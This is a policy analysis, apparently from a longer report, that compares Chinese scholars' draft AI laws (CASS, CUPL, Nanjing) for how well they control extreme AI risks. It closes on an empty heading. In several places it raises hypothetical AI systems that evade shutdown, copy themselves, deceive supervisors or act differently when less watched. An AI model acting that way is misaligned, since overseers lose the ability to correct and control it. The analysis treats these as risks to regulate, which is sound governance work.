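Version 1.0 would create a National AI Office, with counterparts in the provinces and larger cities (Article 12). The office would write rules, organise standards, arrange monitoring and audits, and investigate violations. Two of its tasks in Article 51 bear directly on extreme risks: running a system to monitor AI risks and issue warnings, and setting up an emergency response mechanism for AI incidents. Article 57 calls for specialist staff and technical expertise, which the office would need to judge whether a developer's safety assessment was adequate.

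The drafters wanted to avoid what Chinese officials call "nine dragons governing the water", where many agencies claim authority over the same subject and none is clearly responsible. Such confusion would be dangerous in an emergency. If an AI agent broke into computer systems across several industries today, the CAC, the police, the industry ministry and sector regulators could each handle part of the response.

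Shi doubted that a new office would solve the problem. Scholars had made the same argument for a single privacy regulator, and the Personal Information Protection Law did authorise the CAC to coordinate. Yet the police, the market regulator and the industry ministry still supervise parts of the field. Shi thought the AI office would need explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and that lawmakers would also have to limit existing agencies' powers.

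Qiheng Chen, another contributor to Webster and Zhou's forum, pointed out that existing bodies already have authority over competition, data privacy and the industries that use AI. Lawmakers would first have to identify the harms that existing laws can't deal with, then decide what the new regulator should cover. Extreme risks are a good candidate. No existing agency is responsible for checking whether a model can evade shutdown, so an office that specialised in such questions would take less authority from other agencies than one that also handled deepfakes and copyright.

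In a 2024 essay, Zhou Hui defended the single authority on the same grounds as before and said a law should set out the authority's duties more systematically. Version 2.0 also gave the authority a committee of ethics experts to study problems and guide reviews. The committee does more to meet Shi's request for concrete powers than Shi's request to limit other agencies. In version 1.0, at least, the other departments keep their responsibilities, and Article 12 only requires them to cooperate closely.

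Another possible weakness, which none of the forum's contributors raised, is that Article 12 makes the office responsible for both developing and managing AI. An official who refused a permit might be blocking a project that colleagues had been told to promote. The United States had a similar arrangement for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because critics thought it couldn't both promote and police the industry.

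### Duties on developers and providers

Version 1.0 distinguishes developers, who design and train AI, from providers, who offer it commercially or to the public. The following articles are most directly relevant to extreme risks.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers, providers and users | "Ensure that humans can continuously supervise and control AI" |
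| 33 | Developers and providers | Test before use or release; keep the system safe, stable and in line with its intended purpose throughout its life; keep records that help trace the cause of an accident |
| 34 | Developers and providers | Monitor risks, fix defects immediately and respond to incidents |
| 38 | Developers and providers | Identify and reduce risks, including during data collection, training and testing |
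| 42 | Developers of listed AI | Assess safety and run a quality management system during development |
| 43 | Foundation model developers | "Prevent, monitor, and handle" risks to national security and the public, among other duties |
| 50 | Providers of listed AI | Assess safety; make sure people can intervene in or take over an automated system "at any time" |
| 52 | Anyone whose AI work may affect national security | Pass a security review, whose decision is final |

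Articles 38 and 42 go further than the rules in force because they cover the training process. Developers would have to look for risks while building a model, even if they did not plan to release it. Article 33 also applies before a company puts AI "into use", which could include running a model as an agent on the company's own servers.

But the draft is vague about which risks to test for. Article 33 calls for testing to prevent "AI security risks associated with network data". A cautious regulator could read that phrase broadly, but a company could satisfy a narrow reading by checking for data leaks and hacking. The draft doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents, or AI systems that copy themselves or deceive their supervisors. It also doesn't define an acceptable level of risk or require developers to stop training when they can't reduce a risk enough.

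In an interview with the University of Cologne, the drafters called human control the anchor value for all regulatory activity. Article 50 is the most practical expression of that principle, because an inspector could check compliance by running the system and trying to take it over. The article binds only providers of listed AI, so it wouldn't apply to a developer that ran a listed system purely for its own research. Such a developer would still need staff trained in human supervision to get its permit under Article 25.

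An emergency stop also has to work on a system that is trying to avoid being stopped or has copied itself elsewhere. Article 50 requires that people be able to take over "at any time". Taken literally, this covers both cases, and a test of the emergency stop would have to include them.

### Foundation models

Article 43 puts extra duties on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. These duties apply whether or not the model is on the negative list. Such a developer must:

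- run a risk management system that can prevent, detect and deal with threats to national security, the public interest, individual rights and economic order
- manage its model and data properly
- publish fair rules for those who build on the model, and help them meet their own obligations
- stop serving those who seriously break the law
- set up an independent body, mostly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development, and issue a social responsibility report each year.

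The article doesn't define a foundation model or set a size threshold, so the same duties might apply to a small university model as to the most capable model in the country.

The last two duties follow Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires the largest internet platforms to stop serving businesses that seriously misuse personal data, appoint a mostly external supervisory body, and publish social responsibility reports. Cutting off a customer is effective when the developer runs the model on its own servers, but not once the customer has downloaded the weights.

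The independent body is the more promising idea because it would supervise development itself, where outsiders currently see very little. With access to test results and unreleased models, it could warn of a dangerous capability before launch. But the draft doesn't give it that access or the power to pause a training run, and doesn't require it to report its findings to the authority. The developer would also set up the body and presumably choose its members. Without stronger rules, the body might do little more than comment on the annual report.

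Jason Zhou saw Article 43 and the human control provisions in Articles 25 and 50 as an attempt to mitigate frontier risks, meaning the risks of the most advanced models. He took them as evidence that Chinese and international experts were converging to some degree, though it remained to be seen how the safeguards would be implemented.

Johanna Costigan, a writer and editor, liked the same draft for a different reason. Costigan found the Model Law practical and focused on the present. Open letters from Western technology leaders had called for a pause in AI development or warned of extinction, and Costigan thought such warnings distracted from the harms AI already causes.

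Each view is partly right. The draft describes no catastrophe, and most of its articles deal with everyday matters such as labelling, discrimination and privacy. But it also provides for a permit before development, a way for humans to take over from the AI, and outside supervision of model training. Someone worried about catastrophes would want these measures, and they are more demanding than the current rules. Zhou is right that the draft could be used against frontier risks, although its text doesn't require the authority to use it that way.

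### Stopping a dangerous system

Three articles of version 1.0 deal with stopping AI that has become dangerous.

Article 34 puts the first duty to respond to an incident on companies. The developer and provider must act immediately, and the provider must report to the authority what happened, how far the effects reached and what it has done in response. The developer must also assess whether the fault arose during development. If it did, the developer must warn every other provider that uses the model and suspend or withdraw the product until it has solved the problem.

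The reporting duty has a gap because it covers only *providers*. If a model escaped its test environment inside a laboratory before anyone offered it to customers, the developer would have to deal with the problem but would have no explicit duty to tell the government. A regulator could learn most about loss of control from this kind of incident.

Article 54 gives the authority a broader power, which covers research and development as well as public services. If officials find a significant risk or an incident, they can summon the company, demand changes and require an outside audit. The company may continue the activity if it promises to fix the problem by a deadline and can effectively prevent harm. But if the authority believes the activity "may cause harm", it can order a suspension. This is probably the draft's strongest provision against extreme risks, since officials could use it to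 halt a training run for an unlisted model. However, they would have to know about the run, and the draft doesn't require developers to notify them of unlisted research.

Article 28 lets the authority suspend a permit if the holder has broken the law and a major incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties have followed. The authority may revoke the permit if the holder fails to correct the problem in time, or if another incident or penalty follows the suspension. This sequence gives a careless company a fair chance to improve. It would be too slow in a disaster, but the authority could use Article 54 instead.

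It is also unclear what counts as an incident, because version 1.0 doesn't define the Chinese term, *anquan shijian* (安全事件). DigiChina's translators rendered it as "security incident" in Articles 28 and 34 and as "safety/security incident" in Articles 51 and 54. A developer who took the term to mean data breaches might not report an agent that had ignored an instruction to stop, which would count as an incident if the term covered accidents.

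### Penalties

The fines in version 1.0 are far higher than a ministry could set. For a serious breach of the duties on developers and providers, the authority could impose a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about 7 million US dollars) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 61). It could also suspend the business or have its licence revoked. The managers responsible would face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. For less serious breaches, the authority would order the company to correct the problem, issue a warning and possibly suspend the service. It could fine a company that refused to comply up to 1 million yuan.

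A company that works on listed AI without a permit must stop, and faces a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 63). The fine could be very large for a big technology company, but the article sets no fixed amount as an alternative, so a well-funded new laboratory with no revenue might pay nothing. Some of the companies most likely to train a dangerous model could be in this position.

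The penalty articles also contain what look like numbering mistakes. Article 61 penalizes breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but the duties of developers and providers run from Article 33 to Article 50, and Article 51 lists the authority's own tasks. Read literally, Article 61 wouldn't apply to a company that skipped the pre-release testing in Article 33. Article 63 refers to Article 32, which lets members of the public ask for an explanation, but apparently should refer to the permit requirement in Article 24. A legislature could easily fix these mistakes.

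Under Article 69, if an evaluation finds that an offender's compliance system is effective, the authority should treat the violation as minor and exempt the company from punishment. Prosecutors may also decide not to prosecute companies that meet the standard. This gives companies a reason to build good safety systems, but version 1.0 makes no exception for violations that cause, or nearly cause, mass casualties. As written, a developer whose compliance system passes the evaluation could avoid an administrative penalty for a very dangerous mistake.

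The draft is tougher on compensation. A developer or provider that has failed to meet its duties under the law must compensate anyone harmed by its AI, unless it can prove that it wasn't at fault (Article 66). Today, the victim of a dangerous online model must prove fault.

### What changed in version 2.0

Both later versions kept the negative list. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) describes a licensing and registration system based on it. The drafters included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), so the idea had support among people close to those who would write an official bill.

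Version 2.0 narrowed the filing requirement. Zhou Hui explained that a provider of unlisted AI would have to file only after reaching a certain number of users, and that companies doing only research and development would not have to file. The aim was to save the cost of reviews that did little for safety.

This makes sense for everyday harms, since a faulty app with fifty users can't hurt many people. But it weakens control of extreme risks, because the number of users and influence on public opinion are both poor indicators of how dangerous a model is. If the authority failed to list a dangerous specialised model, it would not receive the filing that might have alerted it to the mistake.

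Other additions could strengthen or weaken control over AI. Tax credits for spending on AI safety would strengthen it somewhat by making tests and safeguards cheaper. The Model Law also proposes special AI zones, whose host cities would have more freedom to govern AI and could pass their own legislation with authorisation from the National People's Congress. A zone might try out stricter tests for advanced models. But cities compete for investment, and a zone that offered easier permits would attract the developers that the national list was meant to restrain. The zones' effect would depend largely on whether the congress let them relax the permit system.

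### Whistleblowers and ethics in version 3.0

AI Safety in China (2025) found that Version 3.0 kept the licensing system and did not significantly refine the earlier proposals on safety and governance, perhaps because the drafters thought those proposals were sufficient. The most notable addition was Article 70, which protects whistleblowers.

Article 70 covers people who report potential major harms, security risks or violations of the law, such as deliberately distorting safety assessment results. Developers, providers and users of AI would need internal reporting systems, and the central government departments in charge of AI would have to open dedicated channels for reports. An institution that retaliated against a whistleblower would face penalties. AI Safety in China noted that these provisions resembled proposals then under discussion in California.

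Protecting whistleblowers strengthens control of extreme risks. The permit system relies on assessments that companies write about themselves, and an engineer who ran the tests may be the only person able to tell the authority that the results are false. Whistleblowers could also report the laboratory incidents that Article 34 of version 1.0 leaves unreported. Version 1.0 let anyone complain to the authority about unlawful work on listed AI (Article 31), but it did not protect employees who might lose their jobs for doing so.

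The protection works best where the law gives employees something specific to report, such as a falsified test. If no rule requires a test for weapons uplift, an employee who thinks a model is dangerous can still report a potential major harm, but the report is much harder to act on because officials have to judge the danger without a legal standard.

Version 3.0 also expanded the law's ethics provisions by adding ethics to its general principles (Article 11) and requiring public-sector organisations that research, provide or use AI to set up ethics reviews (Article 49). It encouraged outside services to review the work of smaller companies without their own committee. This strengthens control slightly, because it could bring more risky projects to a reviewer's attention. As with the ethics measures that took effect in 2026, the benefit for extreme risks depends on whether reviewers can recognise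 a dangerous capability.

Article 24 of version 3.0 requires the government to review its AI policies and to adjust or abolish those that obstruct innovation or compromise safety. This could help the authority replace outdated tests as models improve, but could equally help a company argue that a safety rule was slowing it down. The new transparency and security duties for AI that runs on users' own devices (Article 62) mainly concern privacy and have little effect on extreme risks.

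### Open-source developers

Version 1.0 encouraged open-source platforms and communities but did not ease its duties for open-source developers. Chen criticised this in Webster and Zhou's forum, arguing that researchers who share a model may not have the money for ongoing compliance, and that open models compete with the companies that keep their best systems private.

The drafters changed their approach in version 2.0, which added details on open-source AI and intellectual property (Global Times, *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection*, 2024). This version encouraged governments and state-owned companies to buy open-source AI that met national standards (Article 21) and authorised special tax incentives (Article 22). The national authority would write compliance guidelines for open-source developers (Article 59).

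Article 71 of version 2.0 reduced their liability. The CASS team explained that the rule for a complete AI system was stricter than the disclosure rule for code modules. To reduce or avoid liability for a complete system, the provider would have to prove that it had a sufficiently strict governance system and had taken the relevant safety measures.

That condition usefully gives developers a reason to test a model before publishing it, but the change weakens control of extreme risks overall. Even a developer with excellent internal governance at release may be unable to do anything if a stranger removes the model's safeguards a month later. Reducing liability also gives developers less reason to hold back a model whose dangers are uncertain.

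Version 3.0 went further in promoting open release. It defined open-source AI and would let developers train open-source models on copyrighted online material unless the creators opted out (Article 21). A separate "safe harbor" (Article 81) would shield companies from copyright liability under certain conditions. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) focuses on these copyright rules. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, also presents open-source incentives as a way to support small and medium-sized companies.

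The training rule affects extreme risks only indirectly. It would give developers cheaper access to data if they published their models, which would probably increase the number of capable models that nobody can recall. Most would be harmless and useful. The negative list would be the main protection against the few dangerous ones, because relief from liability or copyright claims doesn't remove the need for a permit. But the authority would have to list the dangerous kind of model before its developer published the weights.

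## The CUPL Scholars' Draft: extra duties for critical AI

The CUPL Scholars' Draft would impose extra duties on companies once the government designated their systems as "critical AI" (关键人工智能). Companies without such systems would face much lighter rules. Companies could build a system without first getting a permit, whereas the CASS Model Law would require one before they built anything on its negative list.

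Seven scholars and researchers wrote the draft. Six work at universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 96 articles in nine chapters. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it into English. The group doesn't appear to have published a second version. In late 2024, Wang and colleagues counted three versions of the Model Law but only one of this draft.

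### What counts as critical AI

Article 50 lists four types:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as the systems that run a power grid
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom, dignity or other personal rights
- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use
- other AI that a statute or State Council regulation adds.

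The first two types depend on how people use a system. Only the third clearly covers a general-purpose model before anyone puts it to a sensitive use, so it matters most for extreme risks. Article 50 sets no numerical thresholds, whereas the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Computing power and parameters (mostly a model's weights) are a rough guide to what a model can do, and they become less reliable as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scale of use is a poor guide to ability. CSET's translation joins the three measures with "and", so a company could argue that a very capable model with few users doesn't qualify as critical AI.

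Zhang Linghan instead described the third type as foundation models that reach a certain level of *capability* (能力) in an essay for *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, the 2024 collection in which Zhou Hui defended the negative list. Capability would be a better criterion, since a regulator could then designate a model for passing a test of, say, finding flaws in software. But a court or company would follow the draft law's article, which refers to size and use.

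Cheng told Global Times that the EU sorts AI into four risk levels and bans some applications, while the draft regulates only "key AI" (another translation of "critical AI"). The draft also sets some duties for other AI, but Cheng is right that it bans no category outright. A model that no one could make safe would be classed as critical AI, the same category as a hospital's diagnostic system.

### Who designates it, and when

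Under Article 62, "the State" identifies critical AI and announces the results, but the article doesn't name a department. Article 59 makes each State Council department responsible for supervising AI in its own field. That works for infrastructure, where the energy regulator could identify the systems that run power grids, but a general-purpose model belongs to no single industry. Cheng raised this problem in the 2024 collection and recommended leaving room for better coordination. Article 58 accordingly sets up a national mechanism that would work with departments on rules for critical AI and for grading AI systems.

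The CUPL Scholars' Draft also leaves the thresholds to later rules. Under Article 61, departments would write grading standards and adjust them as technology changes, based on how important AI is to the economy and society and how much harm it may do to national security, the public interest or people's rights. The test is similar to the one for the CASS negative list, but it doesn't require the harm to come from an attack, theft or misuse. An AI system that escaped supervision without anyone attacking it would therefore meet the test. The drafters may not have had loss of control in mind, but their wording would let regulators address it.

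Departments would have less freedom over the list in Article 50, because only a statute or State Council regulation can add a new type. A ministry could lower the threshold for foundation models, but it couldn't on its own add small specialised models that design proteins.

A provider has seven working days to register on a national platform after receiving notice that its system is critical AI (Article 53). The department then has 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material. The draft doesn't require developers to report that they are training a large model or have passed a threshold, so Chinese officials might first hear of a model when its developer announces it. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the Act's threshold.

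Wang and colleagues explain that the duties begin only after designation, which saves companies the cost of compliance at an early stage. This is sensible for most products, but the greatest risk from a dangerous model may come before designation, if someone steals the weights or the model misbehaves in testing. A published computing threshold and a duty to notify could easily reduce this problem. Developers know roughly how much computing a training run will need before they start, so officials could designate a model in advance.

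### What designation requires

Most of the duties closely follow China's rules on critical information infrastructure (关键信息基础设施), on which the name "critical AI" is modelled. The Cybersecurity Law and a 2021 State Council regulation define this infrastructure as important networks and systems, in fields such as energy, transport, water and finance, whose destruction, failure or loss of data could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public interest.

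| Article | Duty of critical AI developers or providers | Counterpart for infrastructure operators |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Plan, build and use security measures together with the AI; favour trustworthy suppliers; developers set rules for labelling data | Yes, except for data labelling |
| 52 | Set up a security management body and name a responsible person | Yes, with background checks on key staff |
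| 53 | Register after designation | New: a national AI platform |
| 54 | Assess security risks at least once a year, fix problems and report | Yes |
| 55 | Monitor risks and disclose them to users; help users supervise the AI | Mostly new, though suppliers must already tell users about security flaws |
| 56 | Prepare an emergency plan, activate it after an incident and report | Yes |
| 57 | Report a merger, division or dissolution and handle the AI as the authority requires | Yes |

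The government's tasks in Article 62 also have counterparts in infrastructure law. They include random inspections, security risk tests, outside audits where necessary and regular emergency drills. Officials could therefore test a critical model themselves, but the CASS permit procedure doesn't require the authority to do so.

Yang Jianjun, another of the drafters, argued in the 2024 collection that an AI law should fit with the existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Borrowing from those laws is also practical, because companies already know how to appoint a security officer and prepare for an inspection, and officials have experience enforcing such duties.

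Infrastructure law aims to keep systems running. If a power grid stops, the public suffers, so the law tries to protect the grid from attackers and restore service quickly. But if people lose control of an AI system, the harm comes from its continuing to run. Article 56 of the draft takes the same approach as infrastructure law. Developers and providers "may" interrupt operation in an emergency, and they must resume it promptly once the risk is gone. The article doesn't require them to shut down a dangerous system.

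Officials have no clear power to order an emergency shutdown either. They can inspect premises, seize equipment when there is evidence of illegal use (Article 65), and suspend a business after a serious violation (Article 82). None of these powers clearly covers a company that has followed the rules but has a dangerous system on its servers. The CASS Model Law, by contrast, would let the authority suspend an activity that "may cause harm". The CUPL draft does let provincial authorities put a data centre under another operator if significant risks arise (Article 16). The new operator could perhaps switch off a model running there, but the article's stated aim is to keep the data centre operating stably.

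Article 52 also leaves out infrastructure law's requirement that operators check the backgrounds of the people in charge of security and in other key posts. Such checks would be useful against catastrophic misuse, because an employee with access to a model's weights could copy them for a criminal group or a foreign government.

Article 57 could keep a critical AI model from being sold to a careless buyer if the company that owns it collapses. The company's creditors may want to sell everything it owns, including its model weights, but the authority could tell the company how to handle the critical model.

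### General duties on safety

Some of the draft's more important safety duties apply to all AI it covers. Article 42 requires developers and providers to assess security risks before they offer a product or service, and again after significant changes. They can do the assessment themselves or hire someone else, and must keep the report for at least three years.

The assessment has four parts: bias; effects on the public interest and people's rights, along with security risks; whether an ethics review took place; and whether protective measures are adequate. Parts of this list, and the three-year period, closely match the impact assessment in the Personal Information Protection Law. A careful developer could treat an AI system's ability to help someone make a weapon as a risk to the public interest. But the article doesn't mention dangerous capabilities, and a company could meet its literal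 requirements with a report on discrimination and data leaks. Article 54 requires a yearly assessment of critical AI but doesn't specify what it must cover.

The drafters' idea of *anquan* (safety or security) partly explains this. In the 2024 collection, Yang wrote that AI development should first guard against attacks on AI, interference, destruction, illegal use and accidents, a list that resembles the Cybersecurity Law's definition of network security. "Illegal use" and "accidents" could cover a terrorist attack or an agent that evades its supervisors, but Yang's examples of common safety problems were leaks of private data, algorithms that are hard to explain, and misuse of the technology. In CSET's English version, Article 4 has the state assure AI's "safety", while AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) has "safety and security".

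Article 41 requires companies to take measures against security incidents and to match them to the size of the risk, its probability, the state of technology and the cost. This is reasonable for ordinary faults. An extreme risk warrants strong precautions because of its size, but a company could argue for weaker ones by citing a low estimated probability and high costs. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance that a new model will escape control, so officials would have to decide whose estimate to believe. The draft doesn't specify who has to prove what.

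The CUPL draft has stronger incident reporting rules than version 1.0 of the CASS Model Law, which required only providers to report. Article 43 requires both developers and providers to report major AI security incidents promptly, and Article 56 extends the duty to any security incident involving critical AI. A developer whose agent broke out of a test environment would have to tell the government if the event counted as a security incident and the work wasn't scientific research, which the draft exempts. State Council departments would set the reporting procedure later.

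Several other provisions deal with misuse. Article 8 encourages developers to build limits on use into their products. Generative AI providers must already act against users they discover breaking the law, and Article 46 extends this duty to other kinds of AI. This duty would still miss someone who concealed the purpose of a request.

Only Article 81 mentions terrorists. It directs the state to work with other countries to stop terrorist and extremist forces and international criminal groups from using AI illegally, but it puts no duty on AI companies.

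### Special application scenarios and general-purpose AI

Chapter VI has nine articles, each on one use or kind of AI. They apply whether or not the system is critical AI.

| Article | Subject | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | Government decisions | AI may only inform administrative actions |
| 70 | Courts | AI may only inform judicial work; users may withdraw at any time |
| 71 | News | Review before publication; visible labels |
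| 72 | Medicine | Users need the proper licences; AI may only inform medical decisions |
| 73 | Social media bots | Providers control the amount and quality of posts |
| 74 | Biometric recognition | A specific purpose, real need and strict protection |
| 75 | Self-driving vehicles | Licences for testing, sale and transport services |
| 76 | Social credit | No infringement of equal access to public services |
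| 77 | General-purpose AI | Value alignment, regular safety assessments and reporting |

Zheng Zhifeng, who also helped write the draft, explained in the 2024 collection that the chapter should raise the typical problems of each field and guide later, more detailed laws. The rules for government, courts and medicine leave the final decision to a person. This prevents some overreliance on AI, but when an official approves hundreds of recommendations a day, the approval may be only a formality. The chapter has no article on AI for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, where misuse could kill many people or disable essential services.

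Article 77 comes closest to dealing with extreme risks directly. Developers of general-purpose AI must ensure that it is safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means". They must regularly assess its safety based on its risks and capabilities, make it more transparent and explainable, and report the results to the authorities.

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities like a person's. CSET's translation of Article 77 uses "AGI". But Article 94 defines the term as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields, and today's large language models fit that description. If regulators followed that definition, Article 77 would apply to many existing models. If they waited for human-level AI, the article might not apply until loss of control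 was already a serious danger.

Value alignment (价值对齐) means making an AI system act in accordance with human values or intentions. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one common technique. The draft doesn't define the term or specify which values developers should use. The authorities could interpret it as a duty to control political content, which China already tests for, or as a duty to ensure that a model doesn't deceive the people in charge of it. Only the second would help much against loss of control, but it is much harder to check, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently when it has more freedom.

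The capability-based assessment is probably the more useful part of Article 77, because it would give regulators a clear reason to ask whether a model can help build a weapon, copy itself or get around human supervision. Article 64 could supply the means, since it has the state coordinate an AI evaluation platform and keep its test data and standards up to date. But Article 77 sets no interval between assessments and specifies no result that would prevent a release. A developer could report that its model was dangerous and keep offering it without breaking any explicit rule in that article, though the authorities could argue that it had failed to "ensure" safety.

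### Research and free open-source AI

In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk on behalf of Concordia AI, Ng said the CASS and CUPL drafts both had several provisions relevant to frontier safety, as well as exemptions for open-source AI. The CUPL exemption is especially broad. Article 95 excludes free, open-source AI, scientific research on AI, and personal and family use from the law altogether. Military AI would come under separate rules from the Central Military Commission.

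Han Xuzhi, the drafter who defended these exclusions in the 2024 collection, feared that university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments and meet data quality rules for pure research. Han would regulate development whose products eventually reach other people or the public. A company that built a model only for its own research could therefore claim the exemption, even if the model was as capable as any on the market.

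Han argues for excluding open-source AI because its providers can't effectively control what others do with it. He says extra duties would therefore damage the open-source community without giving providers any more control. This is a good argument against making providers responsible for every later misuse. For extreme risks, though, their lack of control after release is a reason to test a model before its weights go online.

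The draft doesn't define "free and open-source". If the exclusion covers models with freely downloadable weights, it would exempt some of China's most capable models, since companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their weights. A company might still have duties for a paid service that ran on the same model, but someone who wanted to remove the safeguards would download the free copy. Removing models above the critical AI threshold from this exclusion would do more to prevent catastrophic misuse than any addition to Articles 51 to 57.

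### Zhang Linghan's case for general provisions

Zhang explained the thinking behind this kind of law in a 2024 journal article, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"). He argued that an AI law should aim to promote development, put people first and take the form of "general provisions" (总则式). Lawmakers would set the main principles and institutions now and improve the system gradually. Zhang favored this approach because no one knows how AI will develop, China's circumstances differ from other countries', the law has to work amid both international cooperation and competition, and China already has experience with internet legislation.

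Zhang stated the priority more plainly in an essay in the 2024 collection. Zhang called China a "leading catch-up player" in AI and, borrowing Premier Li Qiang's words, said that failing to develop is the greatest *bu anquan* (不安全), or lack of safety and security. Zhang therefore argued that an AI law should reduce the burden on providers and tolerate some mistakes. *Anquan* here includes a country's economic and technological strength, so a delay for safety tests can count as a threat to it. The argument is persuasive for mistakes that a company can correct, but much weaker for irreversible disasters.

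A law of general provisions would still help regulators. Ministries could write detailed rules on critical AI under a statute that sets fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations. Because the first figure is a fixed amount, a new laboratory without revenue could also face a substantial fine. Officials could update the tests as models changed, since the tests would be in the detailed rules.

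The drawback is that nearly everything specific to extreme risks would have to wait for those rules. Before the law could restrain a dangerous model, officials would have to set the threshold for foundation models, choose which capabilities to test, define a serious incident and decide what happens when a model fails. The draft sets no deadline for these decisions, whereas the CASS Model Law sets one for the first negative list. If Chinese officials adopted Zhang's approach, a similar deadline for the critical AI threshold would fit it well and wouldn't require lawmakers to predict the technology.

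### Liability, compliance and insurance

The draft makes it easier to win compensation for harm from critical AI, because the provider must prove that it wasn't at fault (Article 85). A provider of ordinary AI is liable if it failed to meet its obligations under the law. The draft doesn't cap compensation, but other laws may set a cap, which wouldn't protect a developer or provider that acted intentionally or with gross negligence. In serious cases, victims can seek punitive damages if someone knew of significant safety risks and didn't act (Article 89). This could discourage companies from testing their models for dangerous capabilities, since a company that doesn't test is less likely to know of the risks.

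Article 90 weakens responsibility when one company builds on another's model. The company that adapts a foundation model or offers a service with it normally bears the liability. The foundation model's provider shares that liability only if it knew, or should have known, about illegal activity and failed to act. Providers of open-source foundation models are exempt from this shared liability.

Companies with an effective compliance system can also receive reduced administrative or criminal penalties, or none at all (Article 93). To qualify, they must cooperate and correct the problem in administrative cases, or admit guilt in criminal ones. The relief is optional, so officials could refuse it after a catastrophe. Under the comparable article of the CASS Model Law, the authority should exempt a company with an effective system from administrative punishment.

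Insurance would be voluntary, but the state would encourage companies to insure their AI products and insurers to develop suitable coverage (Article 26). Zhao Jingwu, another drafter, told Global Times that the aim was to involve the insurance market through policy incentives. Article 44 would let an insurer inspect an AI company as their contract allows, recommend improvements, and raise the premium or cancel the policy if the company neglects safety. It closely follows an article in China's Insurance Law on keeping insured property safe.

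An insurer with its own money at stake may inspect more carefully than a busy official. But insurers set premiums from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They also cap their payouts, so they have no financial reason to care how far a disaster's damage exceeds the cap. Under Article 91, victims would have to recover the rest from the company responsible, which might be bankrupt by then.

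## The 2026 drafts from Nanjing and Zhejiang universities

Zhang Linghan wanted China's AI law to consist of general provisions, but the draft Zhang helped write has 96 articles. On 9 April 2026, legal scholars at Nanjing University released a shorter draft, "AI Basic Law 1.0". It is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 each for the CASS and CUPL drafts, according to AI Safety in China. In October, Zhejiang University published a draft meant to protect users' rights while easing some of the compliance work that companies complain about.

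### Chen Kun's plan for four laws

Chen Kun, the Nanjing draft's lead author, argued in 2025 that China should have four parallel AI laws: a basic law, which would come first, and separate statutes on risk regulation, promoting innovation, and AI in the public sector. The Nanjing draft is a proposal for the basic law. Its Article 2 leaves the details to lower-ranking instruments such as departmental rules.

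The draft has at least 51 articles, about four to a page, so most must be brief. They cover prohibited and high-risk AI (Articles 25 and 26), the duties of developers, providers, deployers and users (Articles 29 to 36), the rights of people affected by AI (Articles 37 to 42) and limits on the state's use of AI (Articles 48 to 51).

Official plans now have a somewhat similar structure. The State Council's 2026 plan, as quoted in Legal Daily, combines a comprehensive AI law with separate legislation on important uses of AI and on shared needs such as data, computing power, algorithms, cybersecurity and supply-chain security. According to Caixin, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC described much the same two tracks in November. A short central law would fit these plans more easily than a long code, though neither statement shows that officials took the idea from Chen.

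However, neither statement promises a statute on AI risk. Chen's basic law can be brief about dangerous AI because a second law would cover it in detail. If the legislature adopted a text like Nanjing's and then worked through the official list, it might never pass that second law. New cybersecurity legislation could help protect model weights from theft, but it probably wouldn't cover how a developer should handle a model that resists being switched off.

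Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that an AI law should focus on building a two-layer framework. The first layer directs the whole industry's attention to important social values and interests. The second settles who decides each question and by what procedure. The second layer matters more for extreme risks, because someone must have the authority to keep a dangerous model from being released. The tiers, duties and rights that AI Safety in China describes in its account of the Nanjing draft mostly belong to the first layer. That account mentions no lead regulator and no procedure for approving or stopping a model.

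### What the Nanjing draft bans

Article 25 prohibits six kinds of AI use:

- harm to national security
- terrorism
- serious violations of human dignity
- large-scale unlawful discrimination
- manipulation of minors
- large-scale unlawful surveillance.

This is a change from the CUPL draft, which bans no category of AI outright. The first two entries could apply to a catastrophe. For example, someone who used a model to plan a terrorist attack with a pathogen would clearly break the ban.

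But China's Criminal Law already punishes terrorism, including preparations for it, so another ban would do little to deter the attacker. It would achieve more if it also bound developers, for example by forbidding a company to offer a model that it knows can help people make biological weapons. A ban on terrorist uses doesn't clearly do this, because the company could say that it offered a general-purpose assistant and that the terrorist was responsible for the use.

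The national security entry is broader. The Biosecurity Law of 2020 treats biosecurity as an important part of national security, so officials could argue that the ban covers any use of AI to make dangerous pathogens, even by a reckless amateur with no political aim. But national *anquan* (here, security) can also include political speech, so a regulator could enforce the ban against forbidden content for years without checking what information about pathogens a model can provide.

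Loss of control fits none of the six entries well. A ban on harmful uses works best when a person has chosen the harmful purpose. If a developer's agent copies itself to outside servers, the developer hasn't used it for terrorism or surveillance, and may have given it a lawful task. To prevent such copying, a law could ban a step that the developer controls, such as releasing an agent that has failed a shutdown test.

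### High-risk activities and the systemic-risk clause

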